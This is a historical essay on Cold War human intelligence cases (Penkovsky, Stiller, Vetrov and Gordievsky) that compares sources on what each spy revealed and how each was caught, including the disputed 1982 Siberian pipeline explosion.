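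This order of events suggests that satellites supplied most of the evidence. Bird (2013), in the CIA publication *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits the U-2 and Corona and says there were few well-placed human sources. Parkinson, who had good reason to praise Penkovsky, also wrote that satellite photographs exposed the deception. By contrast, Bulik said that Washington had imagined the Soviets "ten feet tall" until Penkovsky corrected that impression, but Bulik was one of the officers who ran him. Popular historian Gresham states that analysts used some of Penkovsky's missile intelligence in the September estimate. The CIA's internal history credits clandestine, communications and photographic intelligence together but does not specify how much each contributed.

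A satellite could count launchers across a huge country, which one officer in Moscow could not do. Analysts also had good reason to wait for photographs, because a lone volunteer who says the enemy is weak might be part of a deception. Once they had the photographs, Penkovsky's reports made it less likely that the cameras had missed other launchers. He probably gave the agencies more confidence in the lower figure, but they would most likely have reached it without him.

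### The manual and the missiles in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear-capable missiles to Cuba, and Penkovsky gave no warning. Bulik later claimed that Penkovsky had told the West what the Soviets were planning there. But Burkett writes that Penkovsky did not supply the missiles' locations, and the former CIA historian Benjamin Fischer told SPYSCAPE that Penkovsky was not in a position to know Khrushchev's plans.

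A U-2 discovered the missiles on 14 October. Its photographs showed launch sites under construction and the mobile equipment around them. To help interpret the photographs, analysts had an operating manual for the medium-range SS-4 missile. Fischer thinks Penkovsky handed over the manual at his first session in London. Each type of Soviet missile needed its own arrangement of equipment, so analysts could tell an SS-4 site from one for the longer-range SS-5 by comparing the photographs with the layouts they had from Penkovsky.

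On 18 October 1962, three intelligence bodies pooled the results in the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, which is marked IRONBARK. They reported at least sixteen SS-4 missiles with eight launchers at two sites in western Cuba. The missiles had a range of 1,020 nautical miles, and their crews could fire them within 18 hours of an order and reload each launcher within another five. Sites near Havana, probably meant for SS-5 missiles with a range of 2,200 nautical miles, could be ready in December. *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, issued three days later, defined full readiness as the ability to fire a first salvo within about six to eight hours. *Supplement 7*, of 27 October, still carried the IRONBARK marking.

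Kennedy's advisers could therefore tell him which missiles he faced, their range and roughly how soon they could be launched, but not whether the nuclear warheads had arrived. The analysts found no positive evidence of warheads in Cuba but advised assuming that they might be there.

Penkovsky's admirers make larger claims for his material. Ray Cline, then the CIA's senior analyst, told the historian Christopher Andrew that it let the agency follow the missiles' progress "by the hour". Burkett thinks that Kennedy's trust in it gave him the confidence to order a blockade when he might have ordered air strikes, and that Penkovsky "might well have prevented Armageddon". Burkett's claim is hard to test because Kennedy had other reasons to avoid attacking.

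Fischer (2021), in *Penkovsky, the Spy Who Tried to Destroy the World*, calls Penkovsky's contribution exaggerated and in several instances falsified. According to Fischer, Kennedy's own advisers deny the familiar story that the manual bought the president time by showing that he could negotiate before the missiles were ready. Fischer also concludes from Soviet officers' memoirs and Russian historians that the first battery was ready on 8 October and the second on 12 October, before the U-2 had found anything. The evaluation of 18 October supports him, because it states that the mobile missiles "must be considered operational now". The manual helped Kennedy understand the missiles he faced, but it didn't give him time to negotiate before they were ready.

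Fischer also faults Penkovsky's judgment. Penkovsky proposed placing 29 small nuclear bombs around Moscow, advocated preventive war and recommended killing Khrushchev. During the 1961 Berlin crisis he sent false reports that the Kremlin was mobilizing for war. Yet Burkett praises another report from the same crisis. In that report, given to Chisholm in December, Penkovsky described Khrushchev as less confident than he looked and not ready to fight. Fischer even suggests that Penkovsky, after his arrest, may have tricked the KGB into sending the CIA a false signal of a coming Soviet attack, but admits that nobody can know.

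In his chapter *Oleg Penkovsky, British Intelligence and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2011), the historian Len Scott warns about the difficulty of relying on a single source. Penkovsky's Berlin reports are a good example. Much of what he knew about the leadership's intentions was talk from senior friends such as Varentsov, and the CIA had little to check his account against. Photographed documents were safer to rely on because analysts could compare them with one another, with aerial photographs and eventually with the weapons the Soviet Union built.

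### How the KGB found him

According to the Soviet account, which most Western writers accept, the KGB first noticed Penkovsky during routine surveillance in Moscow, because he kept meeting Janet Chisholm. The KGB had good reason to watch her, since George Blake, a Soviet spy inside MI6, had exposed her husband as an intelligence officer years before. Fischer says that the KGB suspected Penkovsky for at least ten months before arresting him, which means since December 1961 or earlier. He was still meeting Chisholm in apartment vestibules then, so the timing is consistent with the Soviet account. MI6 made a serious mistake in choosing the wife of an exposed officer as his contact. But Blake's part in Penkovsky's discovery would have been indirect, and even that is contested.

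Other writers suspect that a tip from the West exposed Penkovsky. Jack Dunlap, an army sergeant at the NSA who spied for Moscow, saw some of the intelligence that came from Penkovsky. People in Washington also talked carelessly about a new Russian source, and on 25 September 1961 the columnist Joseph Alsop reported that the government was drastically lowering its estimate of Soviet missiles. Duns reports in *The Slow Drip Of History* that the former CIA officer Leonard McCoy thought Dunlap and another American spying for Moscow, William Whalen, had most likely alerted the KGB. Nobody has shown that what Dunlap read was enough to identify Penkovsky. A CIA review of books on the subject called the claim that Dunlap had betrayed him "unlikely" and "undocumented".

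In 1990 a KGB officer told the author Jerrold Schecter that he still could not reveal how the KGB had caught Penkovsky. Carlson, the CIA officer who took over in Moscow, thought this implied "probably a lot more" than a chance sighting, and so did Tennent Bagley, a CIA counterintelligence officer who reviewed the case. Their suspicion is reasonable, but intelligence officers also keep quiet about ordinary surveillance methods.

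Bagley also cited a conversation that the KGB recorded in a Moscow restaurant in May 1961. Wynne asked Penkovsky "How's Zeph?", meaning a woman called Stephanie they had met in London. After Wynne's arrest, interrogators played him the tape and asked who "Zepp" was. But in June 1962 a KGB officer named Yuri Nosenko had already mentioned a "Zepp" to the CIA in Geneva, describing him as an Indonesian attaché. Bagley believed that Nosenko was acting on KGB orders and that the KGB had been interested in the restaurant conversation well before the arrest. Many of his colleagues rejected his view of Nosenko. Even if he was right about Nosenko, on Fischer's dating the KGB had suspected Penkovsky for about six months by June 1962, and it could have gone back to old recordings without a tip.

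The KGB's long delay in arresting Penkovsky is consistent with two explanations. Burkett thinks the KGB wanted to find out whether he was working alone or with superiors such as Ivan Serov, the head of the GRU. Fischer suggests that it may have been protecting a spy in the West. The CIA's 1978 study did not settle the question, and MI6, the KGB and the GRU have never released their files on the case.

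Surveillance remains the simpler explanation for Penkovsky's arrest, and if that is correct, the arrest counts in favor of Soviet domestic controls. But surveillance of foreigners caught him only after he had been passing secrets for months, and clearances and document registers had failed. Soviet leaders were dissatisfied too, demoting Varentsov to major general and dismissing Serov. Vladimir Sakharov, a KGB officer who later defected, wrote that the case had helped bring about a reorganization of the KGB.

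## Werner Stiller's defection from East Germany, 1979

Werner Stiller, a first lieutenant in East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, crossed into West Berlin on 18 January 1979. He had spied for the West for little more than half a year and escaped before he was caught, unlike Penkovsky, whom the KGB arrested after eighteen months. Stiller worked for the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, the HV A (Hauptverwaltung Aufklärung), in a branch that stole Western research, so the most damaging secrets he gave away were the identities of East German spies. The HV A soon lost dozens of these spies, but by 1988 it was collecting about twice as much scientific material as in the year before he left.

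### The Sector for Science and Technology

Western governments restricted the sale of advanced technology to communist countries, and East Germany stole much of what it could not buy. The Soviet Union did the same through a branch of the KGB. *Werner Stiller* (Glocke 2002), a study based on Stasi files, describes how the HV A organized this work. In 1970 it formed a Sector for Science and Technology with three collecting departments. Department XIII covered basic research and had 65 employees, Department XIV covered electronics, optics and computing with about 70, and Department XV covered weapons technology and machine building with about 50. Another hundred people in Department V evaluated the material and passed it on to those who could use it. All other Stasi units had to give the Sector any scientific documents they obtained in the West.

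Stiller studied physics in Leipzig, where the Stasi recruited him as an informant in 1970. He became a full-time officer in August 1972 and joined the section of Department XIII that spied on physics research and nuclear technology. His job was to find and run informants in both East and West. He was never a senior official, although the West German newspaper Die Welt called him the head of his department and a friend of Markus Wolf, who ran the HV A.

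### Contact with West German intelligence

Stiller tried several times to contact the BND, the West German foreign intelligence service, but failed. Stasi-Mediathek's *Sachstandsbericht über die Ereignisse nach der Flucht Werner Stillers*, an archive page presenting the Stasi's own report on his flight, describes how he finally made contact through Helga Michnowski, a waitress at a hotel in Oberhof whom he got to know early in 1978. Her brother, who lived in the West German town of Coburg, put the couple in touch with the BND. They sent coded letters, and the BND answered with encrypted radio messages.

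The Stasi's radio monitors soon picked up the transmissions, and its counterintelligence officers set up a team to find the unknown agent, whom they called "Schakal" (jackal). Its mail inspectors then intercepted one of his coded letters to a BND cover address. Other letters put the investigators on Michnowski's trail. Even so, Stiller smuggled microfilmed documents to the West on a train at the end of 1978. According to Glocke, the Stasi was only a day and a half from identifying him when he fled.

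Radio monitoring and mail inspection therefore worked largely as intended, and fairly quickly. The Stasi's supervision of its own officers was much weaker. Stiller's superiors had described him as reliable, and in November 1978, months after he had offered himself to the BND, he became his department's party secretary, which let him see more of its work. One of his bosses saw him with Michnowski. According to an obituary in the Press Herald, which cites the historian Kristie Macrakis, the boss told him to behave correctly and think of his family, apparently believing that the two were having an affair.

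### The crossing at Friedrichstrasse

The BND planned to get Stiller, Michnowski and her son out of East Germany, and sent him forged identity papers. By his own account, the border guards would have spotted the forgeries, so he decided to leave without the BND's help. After work on 18 January, he went to his office at Stasi headquarters and took papers from the safe of his department head's secretary. Late that evening he used them to cross into West Berlin at Friedrichstrasse station, where the Stasi kept a passage through the border controls for its own agents. He then flew to West Germany.

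SOFREP's *Werner Stiller, East German spy and defector, dies at 69* reports that Stiller had a gun in his jacket and a four-inch stack of microfilm in his luggage. He had sent his wife a farewell letter with 10,000 marks. Michnowski and her son had travelled to Poland that day, and after some mishaps the West German embassy in Warsaw helped them reach the West.

East Germany had one of the most closely guarded borders in the world, but its foreign intelligence service needed a way to send spies across. Anyone with the right papers could use that route, and Stiller knew where to get them.

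Much of the story depends on Stiller's own account. Glocke warns that all his quoted statements date from after the defection and that nobody can check them against the files, partly because so many HV A records were destroyed. His remark about the forgeries makes his escape look more daring, and no independent evidence supports it. In his first memoir, *Im Zentrum der Spionage* (1986), Stiller dated his break with the East German state to the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, yet two years after that he agreed to work for the Stasi and informed on fellow students. In *Az ügynök*, a review of Stiller's second memoir (2010), Slachta (2012) notes that the memoir is built like a novel and tells everything from Stiller's point of view.

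The press also got things wrong. Time's *A defector sparks a roundup* describes Stiller waiting on the platform with his wife and small child, but he had left his wife and their two children behind.

### Arrests, withdrawals and a photograph

Stiller brought out about 20,000 pages on microfilm. With his help, West German authorities arrested 17 agents, and the Stasi pulled out at least 15 more before anyone could arrest them. Federal prosecutors opened more than a hundred investigations. These are Glocke's figures. The Press Herald reports that 17 agents were convicted, which may be a loose description of the same arrests.

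West Germany could act on the material at once because Stiller had left. If he had stayed in his job, a wave of arrests among his department's agents would have made him an obvious suspect.

Stiller also identified Markus Wolf in a photograph. Wolf had run the HV A since 1952, and Western services knew so little about his appearance that people called him "the man without a face". His appearance had been secret for 26 years, but losing that secret mattered less than losing the agents, and probably less than losing the documents, which gave Western services their first full picture of how the Sector was organized and worked. The disclosure lag, counted from the Sector's creation, was about nine years.

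Glocke writes that the HVA never suffered a comparable disaster. But the loss was small compared with the whole network. The Sector's database lists 2,968 sources between 1968 and 1989, although many supplied very little and not all were active in 1979. The network was exposed more fully only after East Germany ceased to exist. According to Physics Today's *The Stasi spies in science* (2009), a man walked into the American embassy in Warsaw in 1992 and offered the real names and code names of all HVA agents. The CIA paid $75,000 for the names.

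The BND had no comparable success against East Germany on its own. According to Aufbau Verlage's summary of Ronny Heidenreich's history of the BND's work there, the service had fallen behind other Western services even before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Stasi officers later boasted that most Western sources in East Germany were really double agents. One general put the share at about 90 percent, though that figure should not be taken literally. Still, East Germany penetrated West Germany far more deeply than West Germany penetrated East Germany, much as Soviet spies had outdone American ones over the atomic bomb. Strict controls in the East were only part of the reason. Stasi agents could also slip into the West among the many people who moved there before 1961, and West German companies had much less reason to want East German technology.

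### The Stasi's inquiry

The Sector wrote its first report the day after the escape. The HV A, the counterintelligence department and the Stasi's criminal investigators then looked into how it had happened. Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, wanted Stiller found and, if possible, brought back to face a military court, where he could expect a death sentence. According to Aufbau Verlage, which publishes the second memoir, the BND guarded him around the clock and eventually handed him to the CIA because Europe was no longer safe for him.

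The investigators also questioned the informants Stiller had run. Most said that in the last months of 1978 he had been distracted, erratic, rushed and very interested in money. One informant wondered how such a man had got the job. Glocke finds these statements credible because the informants independently gave similar descriptions of him and also mentioned things they liked about him. As his subordinates, the informants were best placed to notice a change in Stiller, but the Stasi seems to have collected their impressions only after he was gone.

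The Stasi responded by tightening its internal security. Two HV A officers had to share each office, without knowing exactly what the other was working on. The BStU, the authority that took charge of the Stasi's files after reunification, traces this rule to several failures, including defections, so Stiller's defection was not the only cause. Sharing an office would have made it harder to photograph papers unobserved, but it would not have stopped an officer from robbing a safe after hours.

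The Stasi also punished disloyalty severely. It arrested another HV A officer, Captain Werner Teske, in September 1980, and an executioner shot him in Leipzig prison the following June. Teske had collected secret material but had not given it to anyone.

### What the HV A went on stealing

The Sector recorded incoming material in a database called SIRA. Each entry has a date, a code name for the source and keywords describing the content. HV A officers destroyed most of their service's files, but the database survived by luck. The economists Glitz and Meyersson used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017) to study 189,725 items from sources abroad.

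| Year | Items received |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 9,033 |
| 1977 | 8,590 |
| 1978 | 7,892 |
| 1979 | 6,740 |
| 1980 | 7,648 |
| 1981 | 8,501 |
| 1982 | 7,727 |
| 1984 | 10,534 |
| 1988 | 15,658 |

The number of items the Sector received fell by 15 percent in the year of Stiller's defection. It had already fallen by 8 percent the year before, so the defection probably caused only part of the drop. By 1981 the Sector was receiving more items than in 1978. These totals cover the whole Sector, however, and losses in Stiller's own department may have been heavier. The totals also don't measure how secret or valuable the items were. The most productive source, "Froebel", worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989, some of which may not have been secret.

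East German companies could order the Western technology they wanted from the Sector. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 two sources, "Zelter" and "Joker", delivered chip technology. Nearly ten years after Stiller exposed its methods, the Sector could still fill an order for some of the most closely guarded products in Western industry.

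### What the stolen research was worth

Glitz and Meyersson wanted to know whether all this material made East German industry more productive. They divided industry into 16 branches and estimated total factor productivity in each, which is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. They then compared how much stolen information a branch received over three years with what happened to West Germany's lead in the next three. In simplified form, their equation is:

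change in ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y) + η(patent gap) − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + branch effects + year effects + error

A_W and A_E are West and East German productivity, S is the number of stolen items, and Y is the East German branch's output. The patent gap is a proxy for the difference in ordinary research. If ρ is negative, espionage narrowed the West German lead.

In the 2017 version, ρ was −0.049, with a standard error of 0.013. A branch that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by about 6.9 log points.

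The estimate could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to branches that were about to catch up anyway. The economists repeated it using only the variation they could predict from informants already active in 1970, and then using the loss of productive informants who stopped delivering. Both methods gave a larger effect. East German spying should not have helped other countries catch up with West Germany, and the economists found no sign that it did when they checked 18 other developed countries.

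The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020), estimates that without espionage East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 estimate converts to about 6 percent on the same scale, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Stasi evaluators began grading the material in 1980 and rated only 2.8 percent of what they graded as "very valuable", but these items had by far the largest estimated effect. The number of items lost is therefore a poor measure of how much Stiller's defection hurt the HV A, since losing one excellent source could do more damage than losing many ordinary ones. The grades are not entirely reliable either, because the lowest-rated items also seemed to help, while those rated in the middle did not.

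Espionage also appears to have displaced research at home. Branches that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patent counts may overstate the decline in research, since engineers copying a Western computer may learn a good deal without producing anything patentable. But Macrakis reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008). She argues that scientific espionage ultimately failed because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and because the money spent on theft weakened East Germany's own innovation. Jonathan Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, also disputes the Stasi's reputation for success.

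Glitz and Meyersson call the program a success, but their results for electronics are closer to Macrakis's view than that suggests. About two-thirds of the items they could assign to a branch concerned computers and electronics. Yet West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany in that branch grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. By their 2017 estimate, it would have reached 562 percent without espionage. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

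## Vladimir Vetrov and the Farewell dossier

The Soviet counterpart of Stiller's Sector was Directorate T, part of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, and it also lost its secrets through an officer who volunteered to spy. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated stolen Western technology in Moscow, spied for France from the spring of 1981 until February 1982. French intelligence gave him the code name Farewell. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that he photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. The documents did the KGB serious damage, but the best-known part of the story, in which sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline, probably never happened.

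Gus Weiss, a main source on the case, also took part in it. He worked on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the American president, and proposed one of the American responses to Vetrov's material.

### The shopping list

The KGB set up Directorate T in 1970, building on an older department. Its officers abroad, who belonged to Line X, were assigned what to steal. Weapons designers in 12 industries asked for the Western documents and equipment they needed, and the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) compiled these requests into a list and divided the work among the collectors.

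The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reproduces some of the entries. In one from the mid-1970s, the VPK told the KGB to get documents on the IBM 370 computer, which Soviet engineers were copying. The VPK also approved more than 200,000 rubles for research papers on American missile defense. By the early 1980s, it was issuing over 3,500 requests a year and setting aside half a billion rubles (roughly $1.4 billion) annually to pay for them.

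The KGB and the GRU did most of the collecting, with help from the East European services. Civilian bodies took part, including the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology, where Penkovsky had looked after foreign delegations. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how this committee arranged official exchange agreements to gain access to new technology, and passed the job to Soviet intelligence when open or legal methods failed.

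Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the 1970s, made this much simpler. The two governments set up joint commissions on subjects such as agriculture, nuclear energy and computers, and from 1972 Soviet delegations toured American firms and laboratories. Weiss writes that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which was legal and left the Pentagon no time to object.

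### Suspicion without sources

In late 1973 Weiss took charge of a White House study on selling computers to communist countries. President Nixon accepted its advice in March 1974 and banned exports of the most powerful machines. The ban gave Soviet engineers a stronger reason to rely on Line X, which Western intelligence did not know about.

Weiss and a few colleagues in other departments suspected that the Soviet Union had a master plan for acquiring technology. They asked intelligence officials to look into it, and the officials' replies included "no evidence", "not usual Soviet practice" and "no sources". American intelligence had no standing orders to collect information on scientific espionage and few, if any, sources who could report on it.

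Weiss is the only source for this story, and he turned out to be right. He admits that he had only anecdotal clues, so the officials were correct that nobody had direct evidence, but they were wrong to treat this as a reason not to look. Under President Carter the CIA began reporting that Western computers were reaching the Soviet defense industry, but a government study of technology transfer barely touched on espionage. American officials knew that some theft was occurring, but not how large or organized it was. The disclosure lag for those facts was about eleven years, counted from the founding of Directorate T.

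### How Vetrov reached the French

Vetrov served in Paris from 1965 to 1970. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), he crashed his car there while drunk and turned to Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF, who helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Prévost also worked with the DST (Direction de la surveillance du territoire), the French domestic counterespionage service. Oleson relies heavily on an unpublished paper by David Major, a former FBI representative at the National Security Council, and warns that his article may contain errors.

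Vetrov had become disillusioned with Soviet life, and around the end of 1980 he contacted Prévost again and offered to spy. The DST was not supposed to operate abroad, but Vetrov insisted on dealing with it because he believed that the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service, the SDECE. A French businessman in Moscow met him at first, and then a military attaché and his wife took over. Vetrov and the attaché's wife exchanged shopping baskets in a market.

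The DST was poorly equipped for this work, and according to Major it asked the CIA for help. The Americans supplied a camera disguised as a pen and watched for KGB surveillance. The DST's inexperience may have protected Vetrov. The KGB had found Penkovsky by watching the wife of a known MI6 officer, but it had little reason to expect a French police agency to be running an agent in Moscow. Vetrov was probably also lucky, since an attaché's household would normally have attracted attention.

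### What the documents contained

Vetrov evaluated the material Line X sent home, so he could see the whole program. He gave the French the names of more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and more than 100 leads to the people they had recruited. He also supplied a list of the Soviet organizations involved and summaries of what Directorate T wanted, had obtained and still lacked.

Weiss says the documents showed that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the US Department of Defense says about one-third of VPK requirements were wholly or partly met each year. The two figures may be compatible, because collectors kept pursuing unmet requests. If they met a third of the outstanding requests each year, they would have met about 70 percent of any year's list after three years. The figures also cover different groups, since the VPK sent requests to every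 collector, not only to Line X.

Between 1976 and 1980, the VPK's collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 technical documents. Soviet military projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years in developing radars for their own aircraft. The Department of Defense concedes that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings to make themselves look important. The department also had a reason to stress the losses, because it wanted tighter export controls.

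Some of this material was not secret in the West. A French official who studied Vetrov's papers complained that Soviet spies were getting most of their information from open sources (*How the Secrets Moved East*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997). But the Department of Defense estimated that Western governments classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled about 76 percent of the acquisitions the Soviets valued most. Both the democracies' openness and their failure to protect restricted material contributed to the losses.

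### The stabbing in Moscow

The police arrested Vetrov for murder after he stabbed his mistress in a parked car in Moscow and killed a man who came up to the window. The KGB did not discover Vetrov's spying through surveillance or vetting. The main accounts disagree on almost everything else.

| | Weiss | Oleson | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the stabbing | about January 1982 | February 1982 | November 1982 |
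| Man killed | a KGB officer | a KGB officer | a passer-by |
| Prison sentence | not given | 12 years | 15 years |
| How the KGB learned of the spying | the investigation after his arrest | a careless letter to his wife | partly from his mistress |
| Execution | 1983 | January 1983 | probably late 1983 |

The stabbing most likely happened in February 1982, since Vetrov missed a meeting with his French contact that month. Oleson suggests that Vetrov killed the man because he thought the KGB had come to arrest him.

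Other accounts date Vetrov's execution to 23 January 1985, which is probably right because it is more precise and leaves time for an interrogation and a treason trial. January 1983 seems too early, since he had been tried and sentenced for murder only the previous autumn, and *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reports that the KGB did not send for him from his labor camp until the autumn of 1983. The magazine's own date, late 1983, comes from unnamed former KGB officers, and Weiss cites no source for his. None of these accounts rests on a published court record.

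In another version, a Soviet spy in a Western service sent Moscow part of the list of Line X officers in Vetrov's handwriting. If that is true, Soviet espionage abroad helped to expose him, but he was already in prison. Soviet domestic controls had failed to detect him during the roughly ten months he was passing documents. Penkovsky lasted longer than that, so we can't tell whether the KGB would have caught Vetrov if he had stayed out of trouble.

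### Expulsions and export controls

President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa on 19 July 1981, and the CIA received the documents in August. Sharing the intelligence reduced American unease about Mitterrand's support from Communists, according to the publisher's description of Kostin and Raynaud's book on the case, *Farewell* (2011).

The Western services shared the material with only a few people while Vetrov was still supplying it. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, more than a year after it lost contact with him. Oleson writes that other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the following year and that the KGB withdrew 200 more before anyone could act against them. Weiss gives a lower total of about 200 intelligence officers and sources expelled or compromised. Vetrov's information also exposed agents such as Pierre Bourdiol,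 a French engineer who supplied information on the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, a planning chief at a West German aircraft company.

The American government also tried to make theft harder. The CIA created a center to study technology transfer, and the Pentagon looked for ways to tighten controls. Weiss credits Vetrov's reports with the emphasis on protecting technology in Reagan's January 1983 directive on relations with the Soviet Union. But the FBI thought officials were overstating the losses, and universities and companies resisted limits on contact with Soviet scientists. Steve Bryen, who ran technology security at the Pentagon, recalled having to fight to get Soviet students off a supercomputer at an American air base.

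Weiss claims that the expulsions made Line X operations in Europe collapse, and that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". The loss of so many experienced officers must have hurt, but the second claim is too strong. According to Oleson, about half of Line X's material came from East European services, and the East Germans and Czechs were especially important. The Stasi's haul, at least, kept growing after the expulsions. Weiss himself says that some GRU officers escaped exposure. He had helped plan the American response and later received a White House award for it, so his judgment of its success needs support from someone less involved.

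### The altered products

The CIA learned from Vetrov's documents what the Soviets still wanted. In January 1982, Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply some of these items itself, after tampering with them so that they would look genuine on arrival but fail later. Weiss believed the plan would work even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Casey liked the idea and Reagan approved it.

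Weiss describes a joint program in which the CIA handled overseas operations, the FBI handled domestic ones, and American companies helped prepare the products. He says that doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, that faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defense. He also says, based on a conversation with NASA's head, that the Soviet space shuttle was a design the agency had rejected.

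The program very probably existed. Weiss knew the people who ran it, and the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology* reported on it in 1986. The extent of the damage is far less certain. Weiss gives no count of failed machines and cites no Soviet record of them. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, confirmed in 2004 that the KGB had secretly bought banned Western equipment but said that it checked its purchases thoroughly.

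The American accounts also contradict each other. Weiss says the Soviets never detected the program. But Thomas Reed, who had served with Weiss on the NSC staff, writes that the Soviets eventually realized they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer tell which of their equipment was sound. His account appears in *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004), an excerpt from his memoir. If Weiss is right, the program cannot have spread the general distrust that Reed describes.

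### The pipeline explosion

Reed's memoir made the operation famous. In his account, the Soviet Union needed software to control the pumps and valves of a new pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Americans refused to sell it, so the KGB sent an agent to steal it from a Canadian supplier. Vetrov's information alerted American intelligence, which worked with the Canadians to hide a malicious program in the software. After the pipeline had run normally for a while, the program changed the pump speeds and valve settings, and the pressure burst the welds. Reed calls the result "the most monumental nonnuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He writes that the air force's intelligence chief estimated its force at three kilotons, and that American officers feared a missile launch or a nuclear test until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

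Reed had no direct part in the operation. He drew on Weiss's unpublished notes, and says that Weiss did not explain the remark to him for another 20 years. He also writes that nobody kept memoranda on the project. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, a 2004 article on the memoir, reports that the CIA had allowed Reed to publish the details, but this permission does not confirm them. Weiss had died the previous November.

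In his own article, Weiss says only that "flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline" and mentions neither software nor an explosion. He may have left them out because they were still secret. Even so, Reed's version depends on Weiss for the link between an explosion and the CIA, and Weiss never published that link.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in Siberia's Tyumen region in 1982, called the story "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He knew of one gas explosion in the region that year, about 50 kilometers from Tobolsk in April. A government commission blamed the builders for leaving out a bend to let the pipe expand and weights to hold it down in the marsh. The pipe rose out of the ground on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold that night. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 meters away. The two lines supplied Chelyabinsk,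 not Western Europe, and workers repaired them in a day.

Pchelintsev had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB, but the dates also cast doubt on Reed's account. Reagan approved the plan in January 1982, and Reed says the first shipments followed within a few months. In an interview quoted by Oleson, Reed says the software was meant to run for four or five months before it took effect, so his own account rules out an explosion in April. Reed dated the explosion to the summer of 1982, which leaves hardly any time for the KGB to steal the software and for engineers to install it. The export pipeline was also still under construction that year.

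The political scientist Thomas Rid examined the case in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* and found no press reports from 1982 confirming the explosion, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents. He concluded that the evidence was too thin to prove sabotage by software. A review of his book in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, says that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the explosion either, and that experts doubt anyone could have hidden such a program in the simple software of the time. *Cyber Attack* (2014), a University of California blog post, adds that no witness to so enormous a blast has come forward.

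The CIA may still have tampered with pipeline equipment, and Weiss's account of the turbines is plausible enough. Reed may have conflated that operation with a real accident, or with a satellite alarm that had some other cause.

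## Oleg Gordievsky, a British agent inside the KGB

Penkovsky, Stiller and Vetrov did most of their damage with documents about missiles, agents and stolen technology. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for MI6 from 1974 to 1985, also supplied documents, but his best-known reports described what Soviet leaders feared the West was about to do. Satellite photographs could not reveal such fears. Reports of them are hard to check, and historians still disagree about how accurate his were.

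Much of the story comes from Gordievsky and his MI6 handlers. Gordievsky published a memoir, *Next Stop Execution*, in 1995. The Economist's *Break for the border* notes that Ben Macintyre based his book *The Spy and the Traitor* (2018) on long interviews with Gordievsky, the handlers and KGB veterans.

### Copenhagen, Moscow and London

Gordievsky joined the KGB in 1962. His father and elder brother were KGB officers too, so the vetting of relatives would have counted in his favor. The KGB posted him to Copenhagen to support "illegals", Soviet spies who lived abroad under false identities. According to *The Spy and the Traitor*, Foy's (2019) review of Macintyre's book for the CIA's journal, MI6 first heard of Gordievsky when a university friend who had defected mentioned that he was disillusioned. The MI6 officer Richard Bromhead approached Gordievsky during his second posting to Copenhagen,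 which began in 1972, and Gordievsky let Bromhead know that he had not reported their meeting to the KGB. Foy dates the recruitment to 1973, while Lume Books, the publisher of Gordievsky's memoir, counts his eleven years as an agent from 1974.

MI6 at first assumed that Gordievsky was a KGB plant and accepted him only after testing him. He brought out KGB papers for copying and asked for an escape plan in return. When the KGB called him back to Moscow in 1978, MI6 drew up a plan named PIMLICO. If he gave a signal, MI6 officers would drive him to Finland.

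Gordievsky never gave the escape signal in those years, and MI6 chose not to contact him in Moscow. It therefore went without intelligence from a source inside KGB headquarters for about four years. But unlike in Penkovsky's case, there were no meetings for the KGB to notice.

In June 1982 the KGB sent Gordievsky to London. In his first three months there, according to Foy, he gave MI6 the largest haul of intelligence in its history.

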